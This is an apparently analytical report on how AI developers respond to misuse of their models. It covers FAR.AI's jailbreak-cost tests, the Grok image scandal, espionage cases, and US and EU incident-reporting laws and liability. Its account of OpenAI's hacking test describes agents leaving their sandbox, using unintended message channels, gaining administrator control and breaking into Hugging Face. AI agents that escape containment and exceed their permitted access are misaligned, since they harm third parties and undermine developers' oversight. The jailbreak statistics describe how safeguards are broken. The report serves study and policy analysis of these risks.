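| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates worked, so someone with similar experience would usually need only one or two tries. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also resisted every candidate. The testers ran Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about two weeks after it returned with its extra classifier, so the result doesn't show how the version Amazon's researchers attacked in June would have performed.

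The result for biology is less certain than the rest. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models, which fits Davies's finding that developers protect biology best. But in a sample checked by hand, the automated graders missed a third of the real biological successes. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The graders missed about 27% in explosives, which would also put every score below 75%, yet the search found universal jailbreaks there. They must therefore have missed fewer successes from the best jailbreaks, but some universal biological ones may still have gone undetected.

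xAI does seem to have improved its biological protection. The expert's candidates included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, which FAR.AI tested two weeks earlier, and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as its predecessor or worse. Grok 4.5 was already available when FAR.AI published its results on 29 July, so the publicity cannot have caused the improvement.

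### What the $58 measures

FAR.AI calculated its headline cost per jailbreak by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 on Grok 4.5 at $58 each, which implies spending of about $3,700. The same calculation gives about $5,000 for Gemini. About one random candidate in 16 worked on Grok, so an attacker, who needs only one jailbreak, could stop searching early.

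An attacker would have to know that he had found a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore estimated the cost for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and then tests the promising ones on about 100 to check that they are reliable. The estimate also allows for near-copies. If ten successful jailbreaks are small variations on one idea, the attacker has to find that idea, which is harder than finding any one of ten separate ideas. By this estimate, finding a first universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini, excluding biology.

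The method used to estimate costs can reverse the order of the fields. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards against hacking at $24 and calls hacking the model's weakest field. In the stricter estimate, hacking is the most expensive of the four fields in which random search broke Grok. The announcement also goes too far in implying that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every field, since the technical report found no universal biological jailbreak on Grok 4.5.

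No attack succeeded against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost per success couldn't be calculated directly. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. An attacker would then have to try more than 300 on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost at least $14,200 when searching at random among the same components. A cleverer method could cost less. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which Timm and colleagues say can work especially well against the best-protected models, though at a higher price.

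All the figures cover only the cost of using the models, and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Someone starting from nothing would have to build it or work by hand. Timm and colleagues therefore present the dollar amounts as a way to rank models, and the ranking stayed the same whichever assumptions they changed. The difference between hundreds of dollars and more than $14,000 is large enough that most objections to the method would not overturn it.

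The test covers only some of the misuse that matters here. FAR.AI asked the models questions and read the answers, but did not ask them to break into anything, whereas the attacker in Mexico had Claude run thousands of commands. To make grading easier, FAR.AI also chose requests with little legitimate use. The orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin projects all had a plausible legitimate use, so a model could pass the test perfectly and still help with all three. The testers did not check whether the answers were accurate, so they measured how often the safeguards failed but not uplift, meaning how much the answers would help an attacker.

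### Whether customers or developers reacted

There is no public sign that customers left xAI or Google over the results. As with Grok's images, most of the people at risk are not paying for the model. The customers known to have reacted to biological safeguards are the scientists in the chikungunya case, whose supplier moved them away from the stricter model.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. That is a fair criticism of a test that counts jailbreaks, but it doesn't explain why the same candidates failed against Claude and GPT.

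Google's later models may be better protected. Gray Swan tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks them. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would include at least one success against Gemini's chemical safeguards about 44% of the time, and against OpenAI's about 13%. Real attempts aren't independent, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Gray Swan's method differs from FAR.AI's, so the figures can't show how much Gemini improved after July.

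There is a stronger sign of change at xAI. F5, a company that sells security products, scores models on how well they resist attacks. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25, the lowest among the leading models. A later edition of the ranking, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, gives Grok 4.7 a score of 93.31, slightly above Claude Opus 5. Such a large rise in a few months suggests that xAI could have protected its earlier models much better had it chosen to.

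The cause of the change is unclear. FAR.AI had sent the developers an uncensored copy of its report before publication, so xAI knew which attacks worked. But xAI was also under investigation over Grok's sexualised images, and F5's score covers attacks in general, so the rise could reflect work that had little to do with weapons or hacking. Repeating FAR.AI's test on Grok 4.7 would show whether the gaps it found in July have closed.

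Outside tests have changed developers' behaviour before, though not always for long. FAR.AI says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its 2025 findings led OpenAI and Google to fix weaknesses in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of its tests measured how readily models would try to talk people into harmful acts, such as abusing a child. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that when FAR.AI repeated this test on newer models, OpenAI and Anthropic had improved again, but Google had lost its earlier gain within one generation, with Gemini 3 Pro almost never refusing.

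## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases. It counts the days from the start of the harm, or from the earliest reported date, until the public could connect the harm with a particular model. The last row is included for contrast. It isn't misuse, because OpenAI's own AI agents carried out that July 2026 intrusion with no human attacker.

| Case | Harm | Who noticed | How the model became known | Days | Main source of pressure | What the developer changed |
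|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images | Millions of images, some of children | The women in them | Grok posted them under its own name | 2 | Governments | Limits on who can make images, and of whom |
| Fable 5 bypass | None reported | Amazon's researchers | They chose the model they tested | 1, from Amazon's warning to officials | US government | Model withdrawn, then a new classifier |
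| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Eight people killed | Everyone; OpenAI had flagged the account earlier | People who knew of OpenAI's internal debate told a newspaper | 10 | Governments and courts | Looser rule for telling police, possibly already under way |
| Mexican government breach | About 150 gigabytes of data | A security firm; several agencies deny it | The attacker left his conversations exposed | About 60 | Publicity from the security firm | Account bans |
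| Chinese spying, 2025 | A handful of break-ins | Anthropic | Anthropic's records | About 60, from detection | The developer itself | Classifiers aimed at the riskiest users |
| Spying that reached hotel guests | Mail and identity records stolen | Microsoft, ReliaQuest and Anthropic | Anthropic's records | About 200 | The developer itself | Operators cut off |
| Dating apps | At least 25,000 people talking to invented partners | Anthropic | Anthropic's records | About 150 | The developer itself | Studio cut off |
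| Five biological projects | Possible help towards a weapon | Anthropic | Anthropic's records | Over 100, from the bans | The developer itself | Bans in at least three cases |
| Exploit that Google found | Possibly a mass attack prevented | Google | Nobody has identified it | Not known | None | None known |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Stolen credentials and private data | Hugging Face | The two companies compared evidence | 10 | The victim and the developer | Test blocked, some training stopped |

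### Speed, visibility and severity

The speed of the developers' responses did not match the severity of the harm. The Fable 5 bypass had no reported victim, yet Anthropic withdrew the model the day after Amazon went to officials and brought it back with a new classifier 19 days later. xAI imposed its first restriction eight days after the surge in images began, and OpenAI described its looser rule 16 days after eight people died.

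Visibility better explains the differences in days between the cases, but partly because the days measure how long the public waited. The developer may have acted much sooner. Anthropic, for example, may have cut off the dating studio within days of spotting it. Without dates for the changes to its classifiers, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic responds more slowly to quiet misuse than to a scandal.

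Developers' responses to the visible failures applied more widely than their responses to quiet misuse. After the visible failures, xAI restricted a feature for all non-paying users, Anthropic rescreened a whole model, and OpenAI described a new rule for every account. After quiet misuse, developers mostly banned the people responsible. A ban costs a developer very little, and the service behind the chikungunya research was back within days of being banned. The main exception is the set of classifiers and automatic blocks that Anthropic introduced after studying 832 banned accounts.

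Officials pressed for at least part of each of the three broad changes. Customers are not the main source of pressure in any row, and when they did press Anthropic, over data retention and strict classifiers, they wanted weaker safeguards. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but in each one somebody with power over the developer knew which model was involved. In the Fable 5 case, that person could act without the public knowing first.

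### Where the quiet cases stop

The quiet cases break off at different points along the five links between a harm and a better safeguard.

The users of the dating apps did not notice the harm, which is the first link, because they thought they were talking to real people. ReliaQuest's researchers noticed the hotel attacks but did not report any use of AI. Microsoft recognised AI's part in the same campaign without naming the model, and the case of Google's exploit got no further than that. In Mexico the links came out of order, since outsiders identified the model while several agencies still denied that anyone had broken in.

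In Anthropic's own cases, the model involved was known from the start. Publishing them could have cost the company business, but there is no sign that customers left. The biological projects caused no known harm, so publicity could only warn people about possible harm.

The Grok case showed that identifying the model is not enough to produce market feedback. Identification might still bring in officials, but they need legal powers that cover the harm.

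### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production systems. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours, but it didn't know which model had driven the attack, or whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. Few victims have better evidence or know more about AI models, so most companies have little chance of identifying the model used against them.

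Safeguards also hindered the investigation. When Hugging Face gave its logs to leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

The attacker's identity came from OpenAI, largely by accident. OpenAI had been testing how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out onto the internet and went to Hugging Face for material that might help them solve the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe.

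On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network led its staff back to the test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account the agents had used. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected it four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

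OpenAI moved quickly once it knew. On 20 July it blocked the test from running, and on 21 July it announced its part in the intrusion. By 23 July it had shut down work with that family of unreleased models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

OpenAI had responded much more slowly when the problem seemed to be internal. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days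 before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The change after 20 July fits the idea that an outside victim makes a developer take a problem more seriously. But the problem had also got worse. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud systems, and OpenAI seems to have begun containing them before it knew about the link to Hugging Face.

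OpenAI also had reasons to be open that a developer whose customer commits a crime would not have. It couldn't blame a user, and the victim already held evidence pointing to its server. Even so, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left the earlier warnings to OpenAI's own account.

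### Cases that never surfaced

The table includes only cases that somebody made public. Public databases of AI incidents are similarly limited because they rely largely on press reports. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU asks companies in its code of practice for general-purpose AI to watch such databases, media reports and research papers for serious incidents. A company that does so will mostly learn what journalists and researchers have already found.

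Amir, Levi and Livne's study of ordinary hacking gives a rough measure of the bias that selective disclosure can cause. For attacks that companies announced, the average fall in share price after a month was 0.72%. Adding the withheld attacks that outsiders discovered raises the average to about 1.4%, and that still omits attacks that stayed hidden. The bias could be larger for AI misuse, because a company that knows it was hacked may not know that the hacker used a model.

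The table's gaps make the argument that developers neglect quiet misuse look weaker than it is. Attacks that nobody traced to a model are missing, so tracing looks more common than it is. The missing attackers are probably the careful ones, so the table overstates how well outsiders could identify the model a competent spy used. Four of the ten rows come from Anthropic's own reports, while developers that catch misuse and say nothing, or never look for it, don't appear. This makes developers in general seem more willing to act without publicity than they are.

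Other gaps make the argument look stronger than it is. An attack that a classifier stops has no victim and usually goes unreported, so the table omits most of what safeguards achieve. It also omits embarrassing screenshots that developers ignored, because failures that changed nothing seldom get a long investigation. Break-ins where the attacker asked a model to tidy one script aren't newsworthy, so the published cases probably overstate how much models help attackers.

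Suppose attackers use a model in 100 harmful break-ins, the public hears about five, and the developer strengthens a safeguard after three of those. Anyone studying only the known cases would find a 60% response rate, though publicity led to a change in only 3% of all cases. Screenshots can mislead in the same way if thousands circulate and three lead to a fix. We can learn from the known cases how a harm leads to a safeguard, but not whether visible failures lead to one more often than hidden ones.

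### Whether reporting laws supply the missing link

A law could require developers to tell officials about misuse the public would never hear of. California already has a reporting law, New York's takes effect soon, and companies that sign the EU code accept similar duties.

| | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
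| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has happened, or 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm that the model caused or may have caused | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office |

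The American definition is narrow. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident can be one of four things:

- harm from a "catastrophic risk";
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's files that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

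A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

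That last condition excludes most hacking misuse because misuse involves a person using the model on purpose. For example, the spies in the hotel campaign chose their targets, and the Mexican attacker sent Claude more than a thousand prompts. Even a $2 billion theft might not qualify if a human directed it. The weapons condition does cover misuse, but developers have to report such misuse only after it has caused harm.

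The next table applies both definitions to the cases as if the rules had been in force throughout and covered every developer. The answers are interpretations of the rules, since no court has ruled on any of these cases.

| Case | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | No, users asked for each picture | Probably, as a violation of fundamental rights |
| Fable 5 bypass | No known harm | No known harm |
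| Tumbler Ridge | No, eight deaths is below the threshold | Doubtful, the deaths were in Canada and ChatGPT's part is in dispute |
| Mexican breach | No, a person directed it | Doubtful, the victims were outside the EU |
| Spying, 2025 and 2026 | No, people chose the targets | Possibly, for European victims |
| Dating apps | No, people ran the fraud, and the losses were probably too small | Possibly, if European users suffered serious harm |
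| Biological projects | No known harm | No known harm |
| Google's exploit | No known harm or model | No known harm or model |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Arguably | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

The American laws arguably cover only the case without a human attacker. OpenAI's agents got round network controls and passed messages through unintended channels. A lawyer could dispute whether that amounts to deceiving the developer, or whether the test had provoked it. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, well within California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one. If its discovery on 27 June had qualified, though, New York's deadline would have passed on 30 June, eleven days before the intrusion started, and California's on 12 July, in the middle of it. An official who read such a report might have asked why the tests were continuing.

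The EU code covers more because its definition of harm is wider. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists help with large-scale cyberattacks among the risks companies must consider, and mentions child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. But according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the 15-day period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. If nobody traces the attack, the period never starts. The deadline for cybersecurity breaches that BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes may also be meant mainly for breaches of the developer's own systems.

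The code requires companies to provide clear channels for users and other outsiders to report incidents, which could help with tracing. The security firm that found the Mexican attacker's conversations could have used such a channel, though it evidently did not need one.

The American laws also do little to inform the public. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws. California can send its reports to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). The public gets a yearly summary without names, and California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later.

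Reports can be useful even when they are secret, since Amazon's private warning was enough to take Fable 5 offline. But that warning reached a government that could impose export controls. California's emergency office can review reports and pass them on, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a developer to change a safeguard. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of these reports as unclear.

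The penalties are also small. In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, a fifth of the cost of the intrusion fix in the worked example. In New York, the maximum is $3 million for repeat violations. These fines are for failing to report, so a developer that reports promptly pays nothing under these provisions for having let the incident happen.

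### What a victim has to prove

Lawsuits could make developers pay for the harm itself. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss.

It may become easier to prove that a developer was careless. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts judge carelessness by what is reasonable, even where a whole industry does less. They cite a 1932 case that a tugboat owner lost for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that leaves out an inexpensive classifier its rivals already use could face the same argument, and published comparisons of safeguards would help a victim make it.

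Causation is much harder to prove. The victim has to show that the attacker used this developer's model, that the model's help contributed to the loss, and that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented it. The last point makes uplift a legal question, because the developer can reply that the attacker would have switched to another model, as the service behind the chikungunya research did when Claude blocked its questions.

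Suppose a victim is 90% likely to be right that the attacker used the model, 70% likely to be right that the model contributed, and 60% likely to be right about the safeguard. Each point is more likely than not, which is the usual standard in American civil cases. But if the three are independent, the chance that all are true is only 38%. Courts generally consider the points separately, so the victim could still win, but the developer only has to defeat the weakest one.

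Even in the best-documented cases, victims can have trouble proving their claims. A Mexican taxpayer could use the exposed conversations to show that the attacker used Claude, but the tax authority denies that anyone broke in. The Tumbler Ridge families know which chatbot the shooter used, but they have to show that a call to the police would have prevented the killings, even though officers had already visited the home and once removed the guns. Hugging Face would have the least trouble, because OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its agents did.

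Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to follow the nuclear industry, where operators remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate. This would stop a developer from arguing that only the criminal was to blame. But people usually know which nuclear plant a leak came from, while a victim of hacking would still have to find out whose model the attacker used. New York's law (State Senate *S. 8828*) instead gives victims no right to sue over violations of the RAISE Act and preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible.

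Delay makes all of this worse because developers usually keep conversations for only 30 days. A court can order a developer to hand over its records, but the relevant conversations may already have been deleted when the victim files a claim.

### Other explanations that fit the same cases

Some developers' caution, rather than market feedback, could explain the differences between visible and quiet cases. Anthropic introduced safeguards against biological misuse before safeguards against hacking, but that order is consistent with fear of a catastrophe or only of the publicity from one.

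Regulation may explain the rest. Officials were involved in every case where a developer made a quick change for all its users. Visibility may matter mainly because officials learn about harms from the news. Grok's restrictions reached X before the private app, where British law gave Ofcom much weaker powers. If legal power matters most, a quiet harm that officials could see and punish would get as much attention as a scandal.

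Quiet misuse may also get a milder response because the models add less to it, in which case banning the attacker might be proportionate. But speed and scale are also forms of uplift, and one attacker who can rob dozens of companies at once does more harm even with old methods.

Visible failures may also be cheaper to fix. xAI could limit one image feature to paying users, whereas a developer trying to stop hackers has to tell them apart from security staff who ask the same questions. A developer that cared equally about both problems would probably finish the image restrictions first. The public record shows what each company changed but seldom what it spent, so a developer could have spent far more on stopping hackers and have fewer visible results.
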